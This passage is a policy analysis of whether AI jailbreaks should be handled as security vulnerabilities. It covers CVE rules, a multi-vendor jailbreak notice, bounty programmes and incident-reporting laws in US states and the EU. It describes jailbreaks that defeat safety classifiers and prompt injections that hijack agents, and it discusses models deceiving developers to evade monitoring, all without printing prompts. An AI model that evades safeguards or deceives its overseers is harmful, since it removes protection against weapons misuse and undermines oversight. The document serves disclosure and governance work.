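The argument for treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities starts with how developers present their safeguards, which is as security controls. Piao and colleagues found that Atlassian, which makes workplace software, and Anthropic both described jailbreaking as getting round a model's "built-in security measures and ethical guidelines". If the measures are for security, a way round them looks like a security weakness.

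The CVE rules treat physical attacks similarly. These attacks do not normally count, because someone who can take a device apart can usually defeat its security. But if a phone erases its data after several failed logins and an attacker finds a way to prevent the erasure, that should count, because the attacker has defeated a specific defence the manufacturer built in. A jailbreak that defeats a classifier is a close parallel.

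Under another rule, however, evading detection should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. A classifier is a detector, so this rule would apply to jailbreaks that evade one. A developer that promised to block every request for nerve agent instructions would have made a specific claim, but one that says its classifiers "reduce misuse" has not. Applied strictly, the rule would favour developers that make vague promises, and a developer with no safeguards could never have this kind of vulnerability. That would make it a perverse basis for deciding what to report, even if it is a reasonable way to keep a catalogue of software flaws manageable.

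A jailbreak may still count as a vulnerability if it works only some of the time. The CVE rules require reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, not an exploit that succeeds every time. Some ordinary software flaws also work only occasionally, for example when two operations happen at exactly the wrong moment. Testers can measure how often a jailbreak works, and some work nearly always. In Anthropic's own tests, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the company's deployed classifiers on at least 92% of harmful biology requests.

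A flaw can count as a vulnerability even if it has no permanent fix, since numbering authorities should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave replies that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both can be right, because a developer can block one technique without preventing new ones.

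The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute use the term "safeguard bypass", but they have borrowed methods from vulnerability disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they think bounty schemes could help with bypasses as vulnerability disclosure helps with ordinary software. According to Professional Security, the two bodies started from the Centre's existing guidance on handling vulnerabilities when they drew up principles for programmes that accept bypass reports.

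### One technique, eight services

The case for treating jailbreaks like software vulnerabilities and disclosing them the same way is strongest when a jailbreak works on many companies' models, because no single company can deal with it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". In software security, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled such problems since 1988. It takes reports of flaws that affect several companies, contacts each company and publishes a notice.

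In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), which covers two techniques from different reporters. The first affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second affected all of these except Meta AI. Each technique worked across services with almost identical wording, which the Center took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It described the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", but thought their reach raised the risk of someone using them to get help with weapons, phishing or malicious software.

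The Center notified most of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, then the company listed for Grok, on 8 April. According to the notice, various vendors had provided statements and altered their services. But its list of responses includes a statement only from DeepSeek, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. Microsoft is not on the list. Some companies may have fixed their services without submitting a statement, but a reader of the notice cannot tell which services became safer.

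DeepSeek's reply is a rare public example of a developer arguing about whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The report it received apparently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It therefore considered the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability". The Center's list accordingly marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but the notice's main text includes it among the affected services.

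If the parameters really were invented, DeepSeek's reasoning about the leak was sound, because only real internal data would have meant a loss of confidentiality. But DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked. The label "Not affected" is misleading when DeepSeek accepts that its safeguards failed, and a customer checking the list might think the technique had no effect on its service.

The notice also illustrates the counting problem. It has its own number and lists no CVE identifiers. Under the CVE rules, products that share vulnerable code share one identifier, and other affected products should each get their own. If these services share no code and each technique exploits a separate weakness, the notice would correspond to 15 identifiers, eight for the first jailbreak and seven for the second. If both techniques exploit a single weakness in each service, it would correspond to eight.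 One notice covering every company was more useful than eight or 15 separate identifiers.

### What AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how companies classify jailbreaks. They identified 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. For each company, they looked for a vulnerability reporting policy in the standard file where websites publish security contacts, on the main bounty platforms, on the company's own site and through web searches. They then sorted the policies' passages about AI by topic. Two of the researchers independently classified 100 passages to check consistency, and they largely agreed.

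They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%, and only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI risks. Among companies that supply models, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI risks. Data-science platforms had the highest share without a channel, at 68%.

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Unauthorised actions | 8 | 0 |
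| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Jailbreaking had the second-most exclusions, after harmful output, but only 11 of the 264 companies addressed jailbreaks explicitly. A company may still fix a problem that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. The study runs only to August 2025, and companies were revising these policies quickly, so some entries are probably out of date.

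In the table, companies accepted problems described by what the attacker achieved, such as reading someone's data, but were much warier of problems described by technique or by the content of the output. In the shop example, the company might reject a report of "a jailbreak of your assistant" but would probably reward the same finding if it were reported as "unauthorised access to customer addresses". A jailbreak report should therefore begin with the most serious effect demonstrated.

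The companies excluded AI problems mostly for the reasons already discussed. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably. Only two said the problems could not be patched, including OpenAI, which said they "cannot be fixed directly".

### A wider category of flaws

Cattell and colleagues would avoid the dispute by using a broader term, "flaw", for anything surprising that a model does beyond the purpose and limits its developer set. They would judge this against the model card, a document in which the developer describes that purpose and those limits. Under their proposal, the developer of the maths tutor would state in the card that the tutor gives hints and never full solutions. A pupil who got the answer sheet out of it would have found a flaw, and nobody would need to decide whether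 the pupil had harmed the confidentiality or integrity of anything.

The person reporting a flaw would submit the inputs, the outputs and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The developer would check that the examples support the claim and then decide whether the behaviour violates the card. It could also reject the report if the examples were a biased sample. The reporter could appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which could examine evidence that the developer did not want to show the reporter. Once the developer accepted a flaw, an automated system would keep retesting for it, because a problem fixed in one version of a model can return in the next.

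The weakness of this approach is that the developer writes the standard by which others will judge it. Cattell and colleagues would let the card exclude known problems that the developer can't fix, or doesn't intend to fix, within a year. Their examples include a model released "with no protections", for which prompt injections would be out of scope. That is fair for a model that other companies will build on. But a developer of a commercial chatbot could use the same clause to exclude all jailbreaks, since no developer expects to eliminate them. The panel would be little help if the card contained that exclusion. To guard against cards that are too narrow, the proposal would automatically bring uses of a model into scope once they become common. A similar rule for dangerous outputs would be worth adding.

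Longpre, Ghosh and colleagues later used a definition that doesn't depend on the card. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is almost the second half of the CVE definition, with "security policy" broadened to include safety. That small change removes any doubt that the phishing email qualifies. Their reporting system accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, and uses a few early questions to determine which further details to request.

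This category includes a chatbot that swears, a hiring model that is biased against older applicants and a jailbreak that yields instructions for a nerve agent, so it is too wide to determine how urgently anyone should act. But it lets a researcher report first and leave the classification to people who know the product. That order seems better for jailbreaks, because deciding whether one is "really" a vulnerability doesn't establish how dangerous it is.

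### Recording what attackers exploit

*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that adapting existing reporting systems to AI security is "doomed to fail", mainly because the weaknesses are already known. Catalogues of attacks on AI exist, and most of the attacks apply to almost any model, so another report that a model is susceptible adds little. The paper argues that reports should focus on which weaknesses attackers are actually exploiting and on the details of the system involved.

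They also expect AI incidents to be too numerous for the slow, careful handling that software flaws get, since each hostile request could be a separate incident. Because there may be no fix, they doubt the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until the company has repaired it. They suggest that companies collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that everyone can use them to strengthen the next models. A company that cannot share its model or data could identify the cause of an incident and reproduce it on a public model.

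The argument is convincing for broad families of attack but less so for particular jailbreaks, because models differ so much. In FAR.AI's tests, known techniques produced dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5. Both developers already know that some jailbreak exists for their model, but FAR.AI's list would be very useful to Grok's developer. Waiting for evidence of exploitation would also be reckless in areas such as biological weapons, where the first confirmed use might be a catastrophe. Developers often lack the records to confirm use anyway. Records of exploitation are a good basis for shared statistics and for deciding what to test, but they can't replace reports of jailbreaks that only a researcher has used.

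### The CVE Program's AI work in 2026

In 2026 the CVE Program's work on AI has focused on a different problem, which is that AI systems now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can check and repair them. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its July forum on this (CVE Program, 2026). Some participants described a tenfold increase in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. "Prompt attacks" appear in the record only in a summary of survey comments, in a short list of new risks from adopting AI. Because the programme is under so much strain, it is unlikely to welcome a new and much less well-defined class of entries.

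The same is true of the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial for leading AI companies. Participants can assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other organisations' products, if a person has validated the finding and the supplier has no numbering authority of its own. They must tell the supplier and generally wait 72 hours before assigning a number. The pilot's requirements do not mention jailbreaks. If someone jailbroke a participating company's model and used it to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, the company could help get a CVE number for the flaw, but the pilot has no provision for numbering the jailbreak.

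## Checking whether the law requires a report

The laws written for AI require reports of incidents, whether or not a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes AI developers report a "critical safety incident", and the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty for a "serious incident". Both terms are defined mainly by harm. If a researcher privately reports a jailbreak and the developer finds no sign that anyone else has used it, the developer usually has no legal duty to tell a government. Once an attacker has used the jailbreak, older laws on stolen data and essential services may also apply, though they often require the victim, not the developer, to report.

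### The three state laws

California acted first. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments to it in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

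| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one has occurred |
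| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. Suppose a developer has good reason by 4 March to believe that an incident has occurred, but does not confirm it until 11 March. New York and Illinois would require a report by 7 March. California would probably give the developer until 26 March, because its 15 days run from discovery.

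All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They don't require a report from a researcher who finds a jailbreak, or from a business, like the online shop, that builds an assistant on someone else's model. Because the threshold is based on computation, a developer that trains an equally dangerous model more efficiently could fall outside the laws. The penalties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

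The report can be very short. According to the text of SB 53 on the legal site Counsel Stack, it consists of the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Public-records laws do not apply to these reports, so a developer can file one without publicising the jailbreak. Members of the public can also file reports, so a researcher can report a finding that a developer ignores, but officials only have to review reports from developers.

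### The four categories

The three laws define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. The definition has four categories:

- **Compromised weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
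- **Deception by the model:** the model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour during a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

According to the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

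The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles the capability-gain test in CJS, except that other AI models do not count as available sources, so a developer could not use this exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answer.

### Why a jailbreak seldom qualifies

A jailbreak that only a researcher has used has not injured anyone, which rules out the first three categories. The deception category does not require harm, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer, and in a jailbreak it is usually the user who deceives the model. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, the operators deceived Claude about who they were.

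A jailbreak might lead a model to disguise harmful answers so that the developer's classifiers miss them. This case is borderline because the model would arguably be using deception against the developer's monitoring, even though a user had told it to. If the answers gave expert-level help with a biological weapon, the developer would struggle to explain why this did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. It might still argue that the deception occurred in a red-teaming exercise designed to elicit this behaviour.

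Even a jailbreak that leads to serious harm may not qualify. A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic harm only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the espionage campaign had caused $2 billion in damage, Anthropic could have argued that it fell outside the definition because the operators controlled the targets and main steps. The definition also doesn't cover conventional weapons, so the Yemen group's use of Claude to write missile guidance software would probably not have fallen into this category even if its rocket had killed 60 people.

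The loss-of-control category could fill some of these gaps, because a single injury is enough. But none of the three laws defines loss of control. A jailbroken model no longer follows its developer's restrictions but does what its user wants, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether anyone has lost control of it. The phrase more naturally describes a model acting against the wishes of the people running it, so a developer should not assume it covers jailbreaks.

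The rule for emergencies has a similar gap. All three laws require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this duty applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. Suppose a developer discovers that someone has used a jailbreak to plan a pathogen release for next week. No one has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone, so the 24-hour duty would not apply. A responsible company would call the police anyway, but it is odd that an emergency rule leaves that decision to the company.

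### Promises that become binding

The state laws can indirectly require a company to report a harmless jailbreak. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and lets the Attorney General seek penalties if they don't. If a developer promised in its framework to report universal jailbreaks, that promise would become legally binding. California has the same rule, and Illinois will require frameworks from 2028. Anthropic's promise to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks would become enforceable this way only if it were part of such a framework.

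Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Suppose a company states that its safeguards reliably prevent help with biological weapons, and a researcher then shows the company a universal biology jailbreak. The company would not have to report the jailbreak, but repeating the statement to customers could break the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same prohibition. Like New York's law, it makes an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

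### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American ones. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The requirement also covers open-weight models above the threshold.

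A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to make an incident serious, whether or not a person was supervising the model. Because indirect causes count, a jailbreak that helped someone commit a fatal attack would meet this definition much more easily than those in the state laws. But the definition still requires a harmful result. Bieringer and colleagues observe that the Act defines reportable incidents by their harm and impact rather than by their origins in a security failure. A jailbreak that only a researcher has used therefore isn't a serious incident, however dangerous it could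 become.

The Act doesn't set a deadline in days for these developers, but the general-purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer sends its first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving it.

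The five-day category includes cyberattacks, but it is unclear whether this means only attacks on the model or also attacks on other people that the model helped carry out. A cautious developer would report both. Under the Code, the report should also explain the cause, including any way a user got around the safeguards. An EU regulator would therefore learn about a jailbreak from a report of the harm it led to, but usually not before.

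Another part of the Code could bring a harmless jailbreak to the regulator's attention. Before releasing a model, signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why its risks are acceptable, and they must update the report if they have reason to believe that the explanation no longer holds. If a developer had relied on its classifiers to block help with biological weapons, a universal jailbreak that reliably defeated them would surely require an update, though a narrow one would not. This seems a more sensible test than whether the jailbreak caused harm, but updating a long technical document is a slow way to alert the regulator.

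The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to requiring reports of the weakness itself. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, even if no one has suffered serious harm. They must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

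The Act's definition of a vulnerability may include jailbreaks. It defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include events that could harm people other than the system's users. The phishing email from the shop assistant, which was hard to fit into the CVE definition, might qualify because it could harm the person who receives it. But the legislators were writing about ordinary software flaws, so a developer could reasonably dispute this reading.

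The Act also applies to products, so it generally doesn't cover standalone online services, such as the websites through which many people use AI models. But if the developer also supplies a phone app or a programming tool that cannot work without the hosted model, the remote processing counts as part of that product. The same jailbreak could therefore be reportable for the app but not for the website, even though the distinction matters little to an attacker.

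The Act defines software as computer code, and it is debatable whether a downloadable model, which is a file of learned numbers, counts as code. Free, open-source software that its developer doesn't make money from is also largely exempt. The reporting duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A criminal who downloads a model and jailbreaks it on a home computer owns the system, so that use would not trigger the duty. The duty probably does not cover most jailbreaks of open-weight models, and whether it covers jailbreaks of hosted ones is uncertain until a regulator or court decides.

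### When the consequences bring in other laws

Data-breach laws apply whether or not an attacker used an AI model. In the EU, an organisation that controls personal data must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the organisation must also tell them. Every US state also has a breach-notification law, but deadlines and definitions of personal data vary.

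If a customer jailbreaks an online shop's assistant into revealing strangers' home addresses, the shop must assess the breach because it controls that data. The company that trained the model may have to inform the shop if it was processing the data on the shop's behalf, but it doesn't normally report to the authority itself. The shop's duty can apply even if the person who found the jailbreak meant no harm, because the law covers any unauthorised disclosure. A researcher who tests such a jailbreak on real customer records could therefore cause a reportable breach, which is a good reason to use dummy accounts.

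If a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to break into a bank, the stolen data was never in the developer's systems. The bank has to report the breach but may never learn that an AI model was involved. The developer may know about the jailbreak but not that the attack succeeded. Breach laws do nothing to connect these two pieces of information.

Rules for critical infrastructure similarly apply to the operator. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A 2022 US law, CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report within 72 hours once its implementing rule is in force. Under the New York and Illinois AI laws, a company's duties are in addition to those under other laws, so filing one report doesn't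 excuse it from filing another.

### Five cases

The table is for a hosted model that is above both computing thresholds and whose developer has signed the EU Code. In the last two cases, there are also victims in the EU. The table treats the New York and Illinois laws as if they were already in force.

| Case | State AI laws | EU AI Act and Code | Cyber Resilience Act | Breach and infrastructure laws |
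|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a chatbot to swear | No | No | No | No |
| A researcher privately reports a universal biology jailbreak | No, unless the model itself deceived the developer | No incident report, but the developer may have to update its risk report | No, because no malicious actor has used it | No |
| A narrow bypass gets a model to list software flaws that are already public | No | No | No, unless a malicious actor uses it | No |
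| A criminal uses a jailbroken model to steal a company's customer data | Very unlikely | Probably, within 5 or 15 days | Possibly, if the model is part of an installed product | Yes, by the company that lost the data |
| The same attack disables a hospital and patients die | Uncertain | Yes, within 10 days, or 2 if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts the hospital | Possibly, as above | Yes, by the hospital |

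The biology jailbreak is the most troubling result because it could be the most dangerous item in the table, yet the only report a regulator would likely get is an update to a document in Europe. Under any sensible rule, a developer could leave the swearing chatbot and the list of known flaws unreported.

It is unclear whether the state laws require a report in the hospital case, even though people have died. The case would count as catastrophic harm if more than 50 people had died or been seriously injured and the model had acted without meaningful human oversight. Because three people died and a criminal directed the work, the case would be reportable only if "loss of control" includes a jailbreak.

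### Bills before Congress

No federal law yet requires developers to report jailbreaks. The bill most likely to change this is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) explains that developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. Commerce would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

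This bill could require a report of the universal biology jailbreak even if it has caused no harm, because a dangerous capability can exist before anyone uses it. But that would depend on Commerce, which would decide which models the duty covers and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers. Commerce could include jailbreaks that unlock dangerous capabilities, or limit reports to capabilities that developers find in their own tests.

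The FRONTIER Act is broader but seems less likely to cover jailbreaks. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill, introduced on 23 July, that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the federal government. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. PolicyRisk's summary lists stolen model weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk among the bill's critical safety incidents. If the final wording did not require an injury for theft or loss of control, the bill's definition would be broader than the state one. A researcher's jailbreak still wouldn't clearly fit any of these categories.

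Congress could also remove the state duties. A Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

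### Requiring proof before the report

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the state laws have the order of events backwards. They examine the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which did not involve a user's jailbreak, and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. This is because three of the four categories required physical injury or enormous damage, and the deception category applied only if several disputed facts were all true.

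Officials want a report so that they can find out whether a model was deceptive and whether the danger has grown, but the laws require the developer to decide both points before it has to report anything. Suppose a developer thinks each part of the definition is 70% likely to be met, namely that its model used deception, that the behaviour fell outside a test designed to elicit it, and that the event demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 34% (0.7³). The developer could decide that it had no reasonable belief in an incident, even though each part was more likely than not.

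This criticism applies most strongly to California's law, where the deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. New York and Illinois require only a reasonable belief that one has occurred, and all three states let developers amend their reports later, so "proof" overstates what New York and Illinois require. But a reasonable-belief test helps only when the facts are uncertain. With the universal biology jailbreak, the developer may know exactly what happened and still not have to report it, because the event falls outside the definition of an incident.

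Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether the information is likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks. They would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be necessary. A universal jailbreak that defeated a developer's biology safeguards would fit this approach well. Arnold and Llerena would also let officials demand more detail, since the date and a short description don't explain much.

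### Why the threshold is so high

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the "critical failure" of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal biology jailbreak could have met that test even if it injured no one. The 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's.

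Hochul objected that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the signing memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. Matching California also lets companies apply one definition in both states. In the negotiations, legislators accepted a narrower set of reportable events but kept a shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief test. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes keeping these two provisions as a significant reversal of the governor's proposal.

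California supporters of a new law had their own reason for caution, because they knew that Newsom would reject one that went too far. He had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024 and then convened an expert group to develop a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Burdens on industry are also a concern in Congress, where Moran's office says that consulting developers on the thresholds would avoid unnecessary ones.

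A broad duty could also discourage developers from looking for problems. If finding a jailbreak creates a legal obligation, a company that tests its safeguards thoroughly will have more to report than one that barely tests them. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum testing requirements and anonymous, combined reports to reduce this risk.

It is reasonable to want a specific threshold, because a developer with 72 hours to act needs to know what it must report, but that threshold doesn't have to be injury. According to New York's findings, reports should help the government monitor advanced capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". A universal biology jailbreak can reveal such capabilities while there is still time to prevent an attack. Legislators could have specified that kind of jailbreak, with a test for how reliably it works, and still excluded jailbreaks that only make a chatbot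 swear.

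## Telling the developer and agreeing when to publish

The law seldom requires anyone to report a jailbreak that only a researcher has used, so the next steps depend mostly on what the researcher and the developer can agree. Over about 30 years, security researchers and software companies have developed a routine called coordinated disclosure for handling software flaws. The researcher tells the company about the flaw privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. AI developers follow this routine for ordinary flaws in their websites and apps, but most don't apply it to jailbreaks.

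### The routine in software

Suppose a researcher finds the faulty search box in the online shop and privately sends the shop the steps that expose it. The shop acknowledges the report, repeats the steps to confirm the fault, and repairs the code. Until then, neither side discusses the fault publicly, an arrangement called an embargo. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, report that embargoes traditionally lasted a few months and that researchers could still privately warn other affected companies. Publication comes last. If thousands of other shops run the same software, this is how their owners learn that they need to install the repaired version.

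When a researcher reports a security flaw, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within three business days and asks the researcher to stay silent until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation. It then agrees on a publication timetable with the researcher and gives credit on request. Following this process also protects researchers, because it is evidence of good faith if a company threatens legal action. Cattell and colleagues point out that US rules require civilian government agencies and makers of medical devices to have disclosure policies of this kind.

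### Where a jailbreak strains each step

Even the private report is harder to write, because it needs to include the technique and examples of what it obtained. If the subject is biological weapons, the examples may themselves be dangerous. Blacking out the worst passages makes the report safer to send but harder to assess. In such cases it is usually better to send only the technique, through a secure form, and let the developer generate the examples.

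A quick acknowledgement matters more for a jailbreak than for most software flaws, because an attacker can paste in a finished prompt without any tools or programming skill. OpenAI and Anthropic aim to reply to reports of security flaws within three business days, but the policies with this target exclude jailbreaks.

The developer may not get a clear result when it tries to reproduce the jailbreak. Cattell and colleagues observe that machine-learning models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states. The shop's search box either returns the customer database or doesn't, while a jailbroken model may give a partly useful answer three times in ten. If the answer concerns a nerve agent, the developer also needs a chemist to judge it.

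Fixing the flaw can take anywhere from hours to months. A developer can adjust a classifier fairly quickly, as Anthropic did before it put Fable 5 back on sale, but Cattell and colleagues note that some problems require retraining the model or changing its design.

The embargo is the one step that can be easier for a hosted model than for installed software. When a developer updates a model on its own servers, every user gets the new safeguards at once, so the developer doesn't have to wait months for customers to install a fix. A few weeks should often be enough for a narrow jailbreak of one hosted model, but the embargo may need to last longer if other companies' models have the same weakness.

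Users of a hosted model have no patch to install, so the exact prompt is of little use to them. They benefit from knowing that the safeguards failed, how badly, and how long the developer took to respond, and a researcher can publish all of that without the prompt.

### Which developers accept reports

The table compares five ways an outsider can report a jailbreak. An NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract that forbids the researcher from revealing the information it covers.

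| Route | Who may report | Secrecy | Payment | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No NDA, but the researcher agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic | None | The draft CJS scale |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | NDA, which continues after a fix | Up to $25,000 in the 2025 round | A definition of a universal jailbreak, but no grading rubric |
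| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | NDA | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, less for partial success | A pass mark, but no grading rubric |
| Google, harmful answers | Any user, from inside the product | No NDA | None | None |
| SpaceXAI, jailbreaks | Anyone, by email | No NDA | None | None |

Anthropic opened the hacking programme in July 2026, when it published CJS. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the programme far more transparent than the others, partly because researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Since the risks from biology are no smaller, they attribute this openness to the pressure Anthropic was under after the US government restricted Fable 5. The timing supports their explanation, though Anthropic may also have thought that biology reports were more dangerous to handle. That would be a good reason to keep the contents of reports secret,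 but not to limit who can submit them.

The restricted programme is older. It offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of a system Anthropic had not yet released, according to the company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven companies, *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, recorded that Anthropic was still accepting applications in July 2025.

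OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. A jailbreak with an independent 70% chance of working on each question would pass only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A jailbreak that fails can therefore still be dangerous, so it makes sense that OpenAI may also pay for partial success.

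OpenAI also launched a public bounty for safety problems in March, but it excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers attacks in which a stranger's text takes over a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time, which excludes even an attack that hijacks 40% of the agents it reaches. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Someone with a universal hacking jailbreak could try to report it under this exception but could not count on OpenAI accepting it.

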